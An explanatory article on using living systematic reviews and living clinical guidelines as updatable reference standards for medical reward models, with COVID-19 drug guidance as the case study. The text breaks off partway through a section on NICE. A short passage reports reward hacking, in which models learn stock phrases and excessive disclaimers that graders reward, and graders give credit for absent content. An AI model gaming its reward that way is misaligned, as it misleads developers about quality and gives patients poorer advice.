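# Living systematic reviews and living guidelines as updatable reference standards for medical reward models

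## What are living reviews, living guidelines and medical reward models?

Living systematic reviews are summaries of medical research that researchers revise as new trials come out. Living clinical guidelines are advice drawn from such summaries and revised in the same way. A medical reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers to health questions during training, so that the language model learns to produce answers that score well. A scoring scheme is based on the medical knowledge available when it was written, so it can become outdated as medicine changes. Some researchers propose tying the scores to a guideline that its panel keeps current. The guideline would then be the reference standard that determines what counts as a correct answer when the program computes a reward.

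### How trials become recommendations

A systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the research on one question, using a method fixed in advance. Reviewers frame the question by population, intervention, comparison and outcome, a structure *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) explains in detail. They might ask whether people who have just had a stroke develop fewer blood clots in the legs if they wear compression stockings than if they go without. They publish a protocol with the rules for which studies qualify, so that they cannot later pick the studies that suit them. They then search databases and trial registers, screen what they find, extract the data and judge how far each study's design could have biased its result. Where the studies are similar enough, they pool the results statistically in a meta-analysis. A full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its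 protocol, according to *Chapter I* of the handbook of Cochrane, a global network that produces such reviews (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024).

The reviewers also rate the certainty of the evidence, meaning how much a reader can trust an estimated effect. The usual system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists five reasons for lowering a rating: bias in the studies, imprecise estimates, inconsistent results, evidence that only indirectly fits the question, and signs that some results were never published. A very large effect, or one that grows with the dose, can raise the rating.

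Each outcome gets its own certainty rating. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) gives the example of baricitinib, a drug for severe COVID-19. Based on four trials with 10,815 patients, estimated deaths were 110 per 1,000 with the drug and 130 per 1,000 without it. Certainty was high for deaths but moderate for the need for mechanical ventilation, where the estimate was less precise.

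A review summarizes the evidence but doesn't recommend what to do. A guideline panel, usually made up of clinicians, methods experts and patients, makes recommendations and rates each one as strong or conditional (also called weak). Nearly all well-informed patients would want to follow a strong recommendation. Most would want to follow a conditional one, but a minority would reasonably choose differently because of their circumstances or values. Under *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), the panel's main considerations are the balance of benefits against harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and what patients value. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary.

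Certainty and strength can therefore diverge. Trials may show beyond much doubt that a drug brings a small benefit and a common side effect, and the right recommendation is still conditional, because patients differ over whether the trade is worth it. The reverse case causes more trouble. Panels should normally make strong recommendations only on high or moderate certainty, but the GRADE working group recognises five exceptions, which Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, set out with examples:

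- Weak evidence points to a benefit in a life-threatening illness. The World Health Organization strongly recommended the antiviral oseltamivir for avian influenza on indirect evidence from seasonal flu.
- The benefit is uncertain and the harm well established, as with azathioprine plus prednisone for scarring of the lungs.
- Two options seem equally good on weak evidence, and one is clearly safer or cheaper.
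- Two options are equally good on strong evidence, and one may be riskier.
- The treatment might do catastrophic harm.

These exceptions are common. Chong and colleagues looked at eight Irish national guidelines, half of them about emergencies, and found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations (64%) were based on low or very low certainty evidence, or had no studies to support them. Of the 78 rated low or very low, 55 fitted one of the five exceptions, though no guideline mentioned this.

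*Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* (Qureshi, Ross and colleagues, 2025) reports that 73% of 2,303 strong recommendations by US medical societies had evidence rated below "strong". That figure somewhat overstates the problem because it counts moderate evidence as a mismatch, and GRADE does not. Excluding the moderate cases leaves 918 recommendations, or 40%.

Anyone who copies advice from a guideline needs to keep the strength of the recommendation separate from the certainty of the evidence. Strength is a guide to what to do now. Certainty roughly indicates how likely the next trial is to change that advice, so even a strong recommendation may change if it rests on low-certainty evidence.

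### What makes a review or a guideline living

Elliott, Turner and colleagues introduced the idea in *Living Systematic Reviews* (2014) because ordinary reviews kept going out of date. They cited an analysis of 792 study reports included in 73 reviews on brain and spinal injury. The median time between the publication of a study and the publication of the review that included it ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 years. They also cited an estimate that, two years after publication, 23% of reviews that haven't been updated are missing evidence that would substantively change their conclusions about benefit or harm.

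*Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) and other later papers repeat the first figure as typical of medicine in general, but data from one specialty can't support that claim. The analysis also left out studies that every review missed, so the real delay was probably longer even within that specialty.

A living systematic review is one that a team keeps updating by searching for new studies and adding relevant ones as they appear. The core methods are the same as for other systematic reviews, and Cochrane (2019) describes living mode as an approach to updating, which a team can adopt and later drop. In living mode, the team searches the main databases every month and follows predefined rules for when to add a new study to the analysis. Cochrane advises using this approach only if the question matters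 to decision-makers, the existing evidence leaves real uncertainty, and new studies that could change the answer are on the way.

A team that repeats a significance test each time it adds a new trial to a review will eventually get a positive result by chance, and early estimates are also unstable. Elliott and colleagues suggested sequential methods, which require stronger evidence at each interim analysis, or Bayesian methods, which use prior assumptions to stabilise early estimates. Specialists still disagree about whether either is necessary. Natarajan and colleagues report a sensible compromise in which reviews that only summarise the best current evidence can go without these methods, but they may matter where a result triggers a decision, such as a new recommendation. If that result were a false positive, a reward based on the guideline would carry the same error.

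A living guideline applies the same approach to clinical advice. *The Living Guidelines Handbook* (Australian Living Evidence Consortium, 2022) treats each recommendation as the unit of update, so a panel can revise its advice on one drug without changing the rest of the document. Some recommendations in a living guideline may not be continually updated. The consortium's working standard is to search for new evidence at least every three months, and to consider and publish updated recommendations every six months.

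Not every new study sends the panel back to work. The consortium describes several kinds of trigger, which the panel should agree on beforehand so that nobody can wave through a welcome result and sit on an awkward one:

| Trigger | The panel reconsiders when |
|---|---|
| Size | new studies reach a set number of participants or events |
| Precision | the pooled confidence interval shifts relative to a threshold for decision |
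| Certainty | the GRADE rating changes, say from low to moderate |
| Effect | the benefit reaches a set size, such as 20 fewer deaths per 1,000 |

Triggers save labour but leave a backlog of studies until the next revision. A recommendation can also change without a new trial, for instance when a drug's patent expires and its price falls.

### How a reward trains a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and a training algorithm changes the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy model. The reward model supplies the scores and may be a trained model or a grader with a scoring scheme.

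In mathematics or programming, the score can come from a simple check, such as whether the code passes its tests. Health advice can rarely be scored this way. One solution is to have people compare pairs of answers and train a second model to predict their preferences. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features like length and formatting. They are also hard to keep current as medical knowledge changes, because what a model has learned about a treatment such as compression stockings is spread through its weights, where nobody can find it and correct it.

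The alternative that Gunjal and colleagues tested is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one question. A grader, itself a language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the available weight that the answer earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the grader finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Their experiments used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. Other schemes differ in detail. For example, *RubricRAG* (2026) uses whole-number points, positive for what an answer should do and negative for what it should avoid.

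Suppose a user asks whether her father, who had a stroke two days ago, should wear thigh-length compression stockings to prevent clots, and somebody has written a rubric from the 2008 national stroke guidelines. Two answers both describe the warning signs of a clot. Answer A recommends the stockings, while Answer B advises against them and refers her to the stroke team.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
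|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the stockings | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Describes the warning signs of a clot | 0.7 | met | met |
| Refers the user to the stroke team | 0.3 | not met | met |
| **Reward** | | **0.85** | **0.50** |

Gunjal and colleagues had the policy model write 16 answers to each prompt drawn from a set of about 20,000 medical prompts. Their training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares the answers to each prompt and makes those that score above their average more probable and those that score below it less probable. The policy model receives only scores, not trials or guidelines. With the rubric above, it would drift towards answers like A.

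In the best variant of the method, the grader model reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, a model trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on a grader's ratings without any rubric. However, the same grader model was used in training and testing, so part of the gain may reflect that grader's particular scoring tendencies. The variant that uses an explicit weighted sum scored somewhat lower, but it lets a developer see how much each criterion contributed to a score.

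A language model wrote most of the rubrics from reference answers. Training on these rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 35.9%, close to the 34.8% from rubrics written by people. When the model wrote rubrics without the reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. Much of a rubric's useful content apparently comes from the reference, so an outdated reference will presumably pass on its errors too.

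Even a current rubric would not make the score an accurate measure of quality. *Health-SCORE* (2026) warns of reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce whatever the grader easily detects, such as stock phrases and excessive disclaimers, and neglects clinical points that the rubric leaves implicit. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which the grader awards a high score for information that the answer does not contain.

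### Medical reversal and the date of a reward

In June 2009 a trial of some 2,500 people with a recent stroke overturned the advice in the example. Clots occurred in 10% of the patients with thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those without, while adverse events occurred in 5% and 1%, respectively. If the rubric's first criterion is changed to reward advice against the stockings, answer A's score drops from 0.85 to 0.35 and answer B's rises from 0.50 to 1.0, even though the answers are the same.

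A case like this, in which better evidence contradicts an accepted practice, is called a medical reversal. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019), the source of the stockings case, defines a reversal more narrowly as a practice that randomised trials find to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. It reviewed 3,017 reports of randomised trials from 2003 to 2017 and counted 396 reversals, or 13%.

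Many of those trials tested new treatments, which cannot be reversed because they were never standard. Of the 1,644 that tested an established practice, 396 (about 24%) produced a reversal. That share does not apply to medicine as a whole, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt and leading journals favor surprising results. Later or parallel systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals; for the others, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist. Even so, hundreds of reversals in three journals are enough to make some rubrics in a large collection wrong.

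Guidelines also go out of date when they leave out treatments that have since been shown to work. Lima and colleagues give the example of the 2021 European heart failure guideline, which did not recommend SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, for patients whose hearts still pump with normal force. Trials published just after the panel's deadline showed with high certainty that the drugs reduce hospital admissions in these patients, but the guideline was still unchanged in February 2023. A rubric copied from it in the meantime would have given an answer no credit for mentioning this effective treatment, and might have penalised it.

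A stale criterion is one that still reflects a recommendation that has since been revised or withdrawn. It can do harm in training, because the policy model's pretraining data may well have included the newer trial that prompted the change, and the criterion then rewards the model for ignoring that trial.

Update lag is the time from the publication of decisive evidence to its appearance in a product such as a review, guideline, rubric or trained model. The lag accumulates because each product is updated from the one before it. Living methods shorten the lag for reviews and guidelines, but the trained model does not change until its developers refresh it by updating the rubrics or the reward model and training the policy model on them again.

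## How did living guidelines follow the evidence during COVID-19?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, guideline panels had to revise their advice within weeks or even days of a new trial. The Australian National COVID-19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce and the World Health Organization (WHO), which produced a living guideline on COVID-19 drugs, both described in detail how they did this. Advice on corticosteroids, remdesivir and ivermectin changed in different ways, so comparing these drugs helps show when a reward that follows a living guideline would do better than a fixed one.

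### The Australian Taskforce

The Taskforce, a coalition of health professional organisations, published the first version of its guideline on 3 April 2020. It contained nine recommendations, all based on expert consensus because there were no trials to draw on. *Care for adults with COVID-19* (White, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) quotes the only one about drug treatment, which was that doctors should give antivirals and other disease-modifying treatments only in clinical trials. By May 2023 the guideline was in its 74th version and had more than 200 recommendations.

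*Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance* (McDonald and Turner, 2024) describes the search that began every update, which McDonald, an information specialist, ran almost alone. Each morning in Melbourne he went through overnight alerts from PubMed and Europe PMC, two databases of biomedical research. He then checked the preprint server medRxiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, and the COVID-19 pages of the main medical journals. Of the 129 studies that the guideline used in its first year, 61 came out as preprints. McDonald also set up alerts for retractions. These proved necessary early on, when *The Lancet* published a large analysis of hydroxychloroquine in May 2020 and retracted it within weeks over doubts about the data.

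The search took about 15 hours a week in 2020 and 2021. At the peak, the PubMed alert for trials returned 25 to 30 records a day. One person could manage this because the guideline dealt mainly with treatments, so he could look for randomised trials and ignore most other research. For topics with few trials, such as pregnancy, the Taskforce relied on other groups' living reviews. It also checked its list of trials against that of COVID-NMA, a project that searched more exhaustively, and occasionally found a small trial it had missed.

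McDonald posted a summary of each relevant study to the evidence team, which met at 9.30 every weekday to divide up the work. He entered eligible trials in a shared document laid out like the guideline. Each entry gave the comparison, the type of patient and the sample size, with links to any press release, preprint, journal paper or correction from the same trial. A final column recorded whether the trial was part of the evidence for a recommendation. The panels used press releases for context but could not base recommendations on them.

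The team then revised the GRADE evidence profile, a table showing the estimated effect on each outcome and the certainty of that estimate, and drafted a recommendation. A panel discussed the draft online. The panel could recommend for or against a treatment, strongly or conditionally, or restrict the treatment to research if the evidence was too limited. A leadership group and a steering committee approved the result before publication.

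The Taskforce published its guideline on MAGICapp, an online platform for writing and publishing guidelines. Readers see the recommendation first and can then open the evidence summary and the panel's reasoning. The evidence team built its profiles on the same platform, which kept the recommendations and their supporting data together. When a preprint later appeared in a journal, the team rechecked the data and revised the entry.

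At the height of the pandemic, each update cycle took a week, and a study that arrived a day late could miss it. Sometimes the guideline team published a note before the panel had finished. On 15 July 2020, the research team for RECOVERY, a large British trial, posted its hydroxychloroquine results. Version 13 of the guideline mentioned them the next day, before any formal change to the recommendation. A program that checked only the wording of recommendations would have missed that mention.

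The Taskforce also changed its rules for what counted as evidence. In *Living methods for living guidelines*, White, Turner and colleagues (2024) divide its work into five phases. After relying on consensus alone for the first weeks, the team accepted any study with a comparison group, including small observational ones. From September 2020 it used randomised trials almost exclusively, and it later set aside trials too small to support a useful recommendation. From July 2021 it ranked recommendations by priority, so it added new evidence on remdesivir promptly and kept a list of evidence on minor drugs to add later. After government funding ended in December 2022, the team added evidence only if it was likely to change the direction or certainty of the advice.

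An unchanged recommendation could mean that new trials supported it or that nobody had analysed them yet. A reward based only on the recommendation would be the same in both cases.

### The WHO guideline and its network meta-analysis

WHO updated its guideline one drug at a time rather than weekly. According to the fourteenth version of *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues, 2020), a standing steering committee decides when to reopen a question based on how much evidence there is and whether more is expected soon. Growing international attention to ivermectin also prompted the panel to consider that drug, according to the fourth version, dated 31 March 2021 (Rochwerg, Siemieniuk and colleagues, 2020).

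The evidence comes from a living network meta-analysis, which compares many treatments at once. The MAGIC Evidence Ecosystem Foundation, the organisation behind MAGICapp, coordinates it. Besides pooling trials that compare the same two treatments, it uses indirect comparisons. If some trials compare ivermectin (I) with hydroxychloroquine (H), and others compare hydroxychloroquine with standard care (S), the effect of ivermectin against standard care follows by addition:

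$$d_{IS} = d_{IH} + d_{HS}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(d_{IS}) = \operatorname{Var}(d_{IH}) + \operatorname{Var}(d_{HS})$$

Here $d$ is the effect on a scale where effects add, such as the logarithm of the odds ratio for death, and the variances add because the two sets of trials are independent. The indirect estimate is less precise than either of the comparisons used to calculate it, and a bias in one of them carries over in full. The analysis then combines indirect estimates with any direct ones.

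The reviewers rate the certainty of each result, and the panel also rates it independently. The panel converts relative effects into numbers of deaths using a baseline risk, which it usually takes from patients who received standard care in SOLIDARITY, WHO's multinational trial. For the ivermectin decision, WHO convened a panel of 34 people, including four who had survived COVID-19.

The panel found too little research on what patients wanted, so it relied on its own judgement. It assumed that most patients would be reluctant to take a drug whose effects on important outcomes were highly uncertain, particularly if any benefit was likely to be small and serious harm remained possible. This assumption helps explain why WHO tended to advise against unproven drugs.

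WHO published the full guideline on MAGICapp and as a PDF, with a summary in *The BMJ*. The journal published fourteen versions, the last on 10 November 2023. *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19 (2020-2023)*, by Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues (2023), refers readers to WHO's website and MAGICapp for later updates. Other bodies could adopt the guideline instead of writing their own. In *Therapeutics and COVID-19*, Møller, Chew and colleagues (2022) report that a committee of Nordic anaesthetists gave the seventh version an overall quality score of 94% and judged that doctors in their countries could use it unchanged.

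### Corticosteroids

Corticosteroids, such as dexamethasone, reduce inflammation. In its first COVID-19 guidance, in March 2020, WHO advised against giving them routinely for viral pneumonia, based on evidence from other diseases. *Current evidence for directed and supportive investigational therapies against COVID-19* describes a Cochrane review of observational studies that linked corticosteroids to more deaths in influenza, with low certainty. It also describes research that linked them to slower clearance of the virus in MERS, another coronavirus disease. A later influenza study that adjusted for differences between patients found no link with deaths.

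Early studies of COVID-19 patients pointed in both directions. RECOVERY settled most of the question by assigning patients at random to dexamethasone or usual care. Wüstner, Hogger and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Evidence Informing Treatment Guidelines on Repurposed Drugs for Hospitalized Patients*, traced what happened to the advice:

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | WHO advises against routine corticosteroids |
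| 21 April | The first US guideline advises against them for most hospital patients and takes no position on ventilated patients with acute lung failure |
| 27 May | WHO repeats its advice |
| 16 June | The University of Oxford announces the RECOVERY result |
| 22 June | The RECOVERY team posts its preprint |
| 25 June | The US guideline recommends dexamethasone for patients on oxygen or a ventilator |
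| 17 July | A journal publishes the trial |
| 21 July | The German guideline recommends dexamethasone for ventilated patients |
| 2 September | WHO recommends corticosteroids for severe and critical COVID-19 |

The trial compared 2,104 patients on dexamethasone with 4,321 on usual care. The death rate was 36% lower with the drug among patients on a ventilator and 18% lower among those receiving oxygen without one. Observational studies followed nearly 100,000 patients in the pandemic's first year, but they influenced the guidelines much less than this one trial did.

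According to WHO's *Corticosteroids for COVID-19* (2020), WHO began work on the new guidance on 22 June in response to the RECOVERY preprint. It then waited for more evidence and invited the investigators of other corticosteroid trials to pool their data. Some of these trials had stopped early because RECOVERY had made it hard to justify withholding the drug. The resulting meta-analysis of seven trials supported using corticosteroids in critically ill patients.

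WHO issued a strong recommendation for corticosteroids in severe and critical illness and, at the same time, a conditional recommendation against them in milder illness. "Recommends dexamethasone for COVID-19" would be a bad rubric criterion even after September 2020, because it would reward recommending the drug for people with mild illness.

Some national guidelines did not catch up with the evidence in 2020. *Analysis of COVID-19 Guideline Quality and Change of Recommendations* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2021) examined guidelines from the six countries and organisations that had published the most. Of these, 34 covered corticosteroids, and some published in September and October 2020 still advised against them. The analysis counted "insufficient evidence" and "only in trials" as advice against, so some of these guidelines may have been undecided, which would also have been out of date by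 then.

### Remdesivir

The advice on remdesivir, an antiviral, changed more often. In July 2020 a *BMJ* guideline with Rochwerg as first author favoured the drug. The SOLIDARITY investigators posted their results on 15 October, and on 20 November WHO replaced the *BMJ* guideline with a conditional recommendation against remdesivir for hospital patients, however ill they were. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Recommends Against Remdesivir Use* reported that the panel had reviewed four trials with more than 7,000 patients and found no evidence of a meaningful effect on survival or the need for ventilation. WHO called the data inconclusive and wanted trials to continue, according to UNOG Newsroom's *COVID-19* (2020).

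Doctors in the United States and many other countries were using remdesivir as standard care at the time. According to a news report quoted in KFF's *WHO Issues Revised Guidance Recommending Against Remdesivir To Treat Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*, they did so because a large US government trial had found that it cut average recovery time from 15 days to 10. The disagreement was partly about which outcome should count. The drug could plausibly shorten illness without saving enough lives for the trials to detect.

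WHO first recommended remdesivir in April 2022, conditionally, for people with non-severe COVID-19 at the highest risk of hospitalization. *The BMJ* announced the change on 21 April in *Update to living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (2022), though WHO's own record gives the date as 22 April. On 16 September 2022, WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2022) split the advice for sicker patients, conditionally recommending remdesivir in severe illness and conditionally recommending against it in critical illness, according to the dated history in WHO's *Updated Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2022).

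The Taskforce had already made a similar distinction. It had previously conditionally recommended remdesivir for all patients with moderate to critical illness. After new SOLIDARITY results, it used a formal checklist to assess an apparent difference between patient groups and judged the difference credible. By 1 August 2022, it conditionally recommended the drug for patients who needed oxygen but not ventilation (six studies, 6,904 participants) and recommended against it for ventilated patients (four studies, 1,332 participants).

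The last *BMJ* version, in November 2023, added separate recommendations on remdesivir for people at moderate and low risk of hospital admission, partly because the panel had changed its own standards. It had previously assumed that patients would care about a treatment only if it lowered their risk of admission by at least 6 percentage points. It reduced that threshold to 1.5 points because admissions had become rarer and safe drugs more available. For example, a drug that halves a 3% risk lowers it by 1.5 points, which meets the new threshold but not the old one, even though the trial results are the same.

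### Ivermectin

Ivermectin is a cheap antiparasitic drug that some countries were already using widely for COVID-19 when WHO reviewed it in March 2021. The network meta-analysis included 16 randomised trials with 2,407 participants. Only a quarter of the trials had appeared in peer-reviewed journals; the rest were preprints or unpublished.

In the five trials that compared ivermectin directly with standard care and reported deaths, 9 of 511 patients (1.8%) died with ivermectin and 22 of 404 (5.4%) died without it. The panel was unconvinced by this apparent two-thirds reduction, partly because there were only 31 deaths in total, so chance could easily have produced the difference. The benefit also disappeared when the reviewers considered only the trials at low risk of bias, which supplied nearly two-thirds of the evidence. The indirect comparisons had a similar weakness, because almost all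 the apparent benefit came from one trial that did not adequately describe its randomisation or blinding and had no public protocol.

Rochwerg and colleagues rated the certainty for deaths as very low and recommended ivermectin only in clinical trials, whatever the severity of the illness.

A large Egyptian trial by Elgazzar and colleagues, posted as a preprint on Research Square, reported more than 90% fewer deaths with ivermectin. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* describes how the trial influenced several meta-analyses, including a prominent review by Kory and colleagues. Research Square withdrew the preprint on 14 July 2021 after receiving evidence of plagiarism and anomalies in the data.

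The withdrawal did not remove the trial from the reviews that had used it. Cruciani and colleagues even included it in a new meta-analysis they submitted that August because, according to their *Correction*, they did not know about the withdrawal. Other reviewers retracted their papers and planned new versions without the trial. Kory and colleagues published a reanalysis and said that their results barely changed, but they had also added three studies and dropped another without saying so. *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, a later meta-analysis, listed the trial's figures and marked the trial as potential fraud.

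Other trials also came under suspicion. *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* describes a spreadsheet from one ivermectin trial in which blocks of data repeated, and reports that the clear benefit disappeared once reviewers excluded the trials that seemed fabricated. The usual checks for bias cover how well a trial was designed and run, but not whether it took place, so the INSPECT-SR team set out to develop a separate tool. According to *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics*, Lawrence and colleagues warned more broadly that pooling published summary figures is dangerous when the underlying studies are unreliable.

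The Taskforce removed several ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine studies from its evidence as such concerns came to light. WHO had not accepted the early mortality result, so it had no endorsement to withdraw. By November 2023, further trials had reduced the uncertainty, and the WHO panel replaced its advice to use ivermectin only in trials with a strong recommendation against it for non-severe COVID-19. The panel kept the restriction to trials for severe and critical illness (BMJ Group, *New recommendations reflect the evolving nature of the virus*, 2023).

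### Disagreement between guidelines

Developers who wanted to tie a reward to a single guideline in 2020 would have had to choose among dozens. Zhao and colleagues found 92 guidelines from that year. Only seven had recommendations based on a systematic review, and three of those seven were living guidelines.

*Adherence of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Pharmacologic Treatments of Hospitalized Patients* (Burns, Laird and colleagues, 2021) compared the advice in 32 guidelines drug by drug. The guidelines agreed on supportive care, such as preventing blood clots, and disagreed on most treatments for the disease itself. On remdesivir, nine favoured the drug and only WHO's advised against it. We can infer little from that count about which side had read the evidence correctly, because it includes successive versions of the same guideline and some that predated the SOLIDARITY results. But a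 majority vote among the guidelines would have given a different answer from WHO's.

Only five of the 32 guidelines properly graded the strength of their recommendations, and only two had a set procedure for updating. Rochwerg was first author of those two. For most of the others, a reward model developer could not tell when to look for a new version.

### A thought experiment with three rewards

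The following thought experiment compares three rewards for answers about treating COVID-19. A developer writes the first in late May 2020 and never changes it. It uses WHO's advice on corticosteroids and, for the other two drugs, the Taskforce's original rule that doctors should give them only in trials. The second dates from June 2021 and uses the WHO guideline then in force. The third starts identical to the first, but the developer updates it on the day WHO publishes each new recommendation.

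| Drug and patient | Fixed in spring 2020: pays for | Fixed in 2021: pays for | Living: pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corticosteroids, severe or critical | advising against | recommending | advising against; recommending from 2 September 2020 |
| Corticosteroids, non-severe | advising against | advising against | advising against |
| Remdesivir, severe | trials only | advising against | trials only; advising against from 20 November 2020; recommending from 16 September 2022 |
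| Remdesivir, critical | trials only | advising against | trials only; advising against from 20 November 2020 |
| Remdesivir, non-severe at highest risk, outside hospital | trials only | nothing, as WHO had no advice | trials only; recommending from 22 April 2022 |
| Ivermectin, non-severe | trials only | trials only | trials only; advising strongly against from 10 November 2023 |

Corticosteroids are the strongest case for a living reward. The reward fixed in spring 2020 would have kept training models to advise against a treatment that saves lives. The living reward, tied to the WHO guideline, would also have reinforced that wrong advice for 72 days after the RECOVERY preprint, while WHO collected more trials. A reward tied to the US guideline would have switched after three days. The reward fixed in 2021 would have been right from the start because its developer wrote it after the decisive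 trial.

For remdesivir, the 2021 reward would have matched WHO's advice for severely ill patients for more than a year and then diverged from it. How much harm this would do is less clear, because WHO's recommendations for and against the drug were both conditional. A reward that gave full marks for the current advice and none for the alternative would have reversed its scores in September 2022, even though either choice could still have been reasonable for some patients.

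For ivermectin, the three rewards barely differ until late 2023. But a fourth reward, tied directly to the latest pooled results instead of the panel's recommendation, would have favored recommending the drug in March 2021, when those results showed a two-thirds reduction in deaths. It would have incorporated new trials faster than any panel could, including those that researchers later suspected were fabricated.

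## How far behind the evidence do living reviews and guidelines run?

WHO took 72 days to turn the RECOVERY preprint into a recommendation on corticosteroids, even with a panel on call and urgent worldwide demand for an answer. Researchers have since measured delays across collections of reviews and guidelines. Their figures range from about a month to several years, partly because they used different start and end points.

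It helps to split the update lag of a review or guideline into four waits:

$$L = L_{\text{search}} + L_{\text{decision}} + L_{\text{preparation}} + L_{\text{publication}}$$

Each step between a trial's publication and an updated review or guideline adds delay. A search has to find the trial, and the team has to decide that it warrants an update. The team then extracts the data, redoes the analysis and rates the certainty of the evidence, and for a guideline the panel also has to deliberate. Finally, the update goes through peer review, editing and approval. A guideline panel that relies on another group's review has to wait for that review first.

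The wait for the next search is the easiest part of the lag to estimate. If a team searches every $T$ days, a trial published at a random time waits $T/2$ days on average. Searching monthly therefore adds about two weeks to the lag, and searching every three years adds about eighteen months.

### Cochrane's living reviews of COVID-19

De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025) report the fullest measurements for reviews, in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*. On 1 June 2023 they searched Cochrane's database for reviews of COVID-19 that contained the word "living". They found 40, excluded 15 in which the word referred to people living with a condition such as dementia, and kept 25.

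Thirteen of the 25 reviews had no updates, eight had one, and only four had two or more. Six review teams had announced a fixed schedule of updates every four to six months, and one kept to it. Even so, 20 of the 25 reviews were still labeled living, including seven whose latest version was more than a year old.

The median time from a version's search to its publication was 152 days, and the middle half of versions took between 73 and 302 days. Searches ran a median of 199 days apart, so a new trial would have taken about eight months to appear in a review, with roughly 100 days until the next search and another 152 until publication. That estimate is probably too low, because more trials fall into long gaps between searches than into short ones. It is still far below the delays of 2.5 to 6.5 years in the older reviews of brain and spinal injury, but it excludes the 13 reviews that had not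 been updated, whose lag was still growing when the researchers checked.

De Silva and colleagues compared the 16 reviews of treatment or prevention that were still in living mode with the list of randomised trials that McDonald had kept for the Australian Taskforce. They judged that 241 of the listed trials met the reviews' criteria. The review teams had assessed 118 of these and listed four more as awaiting assessment. The remaining 119 did not appear in the reviews. The researchers tried to avoid inflating this number, for example by excluding retracted trials and those with doubtful data. But they judged eligibility themselves, and the review teams might have rejected some of the trials.

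Of the 119 missing trials, 118 came out after the team searched, so poor searching explains almost none of the gap. Of those 118, 69 trials with more than 22,000 participants in total came out after the latest version of the review, and 49 with more than 14,000 came out while the manuscript was with Cochrane's editors. The one trial already available when the team searched was a preprint with 64 participants.

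The researchers interviewed six authors, who between them had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews. As the pandemic eased, clinicians went back to their normal jobs and funding ran out. Screening was a heavy burden, especially for reviews of diagnostic tests, where weak studies appeared faster than good ones. One team retired its review because new studies repeated earlier work without improving the answer.

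Authors also complained about editorial delays, including a peer review that one said took half a year, and the submission records support them. Cochrane took no more than three months to publish 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021. It published none of the 13 later submissions that quickly, and ten took more than six months. De Silva and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to a reorganisation of Cochrane's editorial process.

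A missing trial does not necessarily make a conclusion wrong, and most authors believed their conclusions still held. They may have been right, since many had planned to update only when new evidence changed the answer. But only one team, which was reviewing the antiviral Paxlovid, gave readers a way to see what its searches had found since publication, so readers of the other reviews could not check. Of the 12 teams that updated their reviews, six reported that the latest version changed the conclusions, two reported no change and four did not address the question.

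Other living reviews have done no better. De Silva and colleagues cite a survey of 213 living reviews on all topics, in which 38% had been updated, and another of 64 COVID-19 reviews, in which the share updated was about half of Cochrane's. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* (Kahale, Elkhoury and colleagues, 2022) reports 76 living reviews published up to April 2021, with a median of two publications each, counting protocols and first versions.

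Some teams shortened the wait for publication by issuing partial updates, short notices that refer readers to an earlier version for the methods. These made up half of the 279 publications that Kahale and colleagues counted. *Annals of Internal Medicine*, for instance, ran brief alerts when new studies left a review's conclusions unchanged and saved full updates for when the conclusions changed. Partial updates are harder to check, since only one of the 138 included a flow diagram showing how many studies the team had found and rejected, whereas nearly all full updates had one.

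For anyone building a reward, the living label is therefore a poor guide to whether a review is current. The date of the last search is a better guide, and in Cochrane's case it was typically five months before publication.

### How long NICE's recommendations lasted

Guidelines kept up better, at least at the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024), seven NICE staff followed 1,182 recommendations in 26 living guidelines from March 2020 to August 2022. They counted each updated version of a recommendation as a separate recommendation. NICE searched for new evidence every week and checked on ongoing trials every month.

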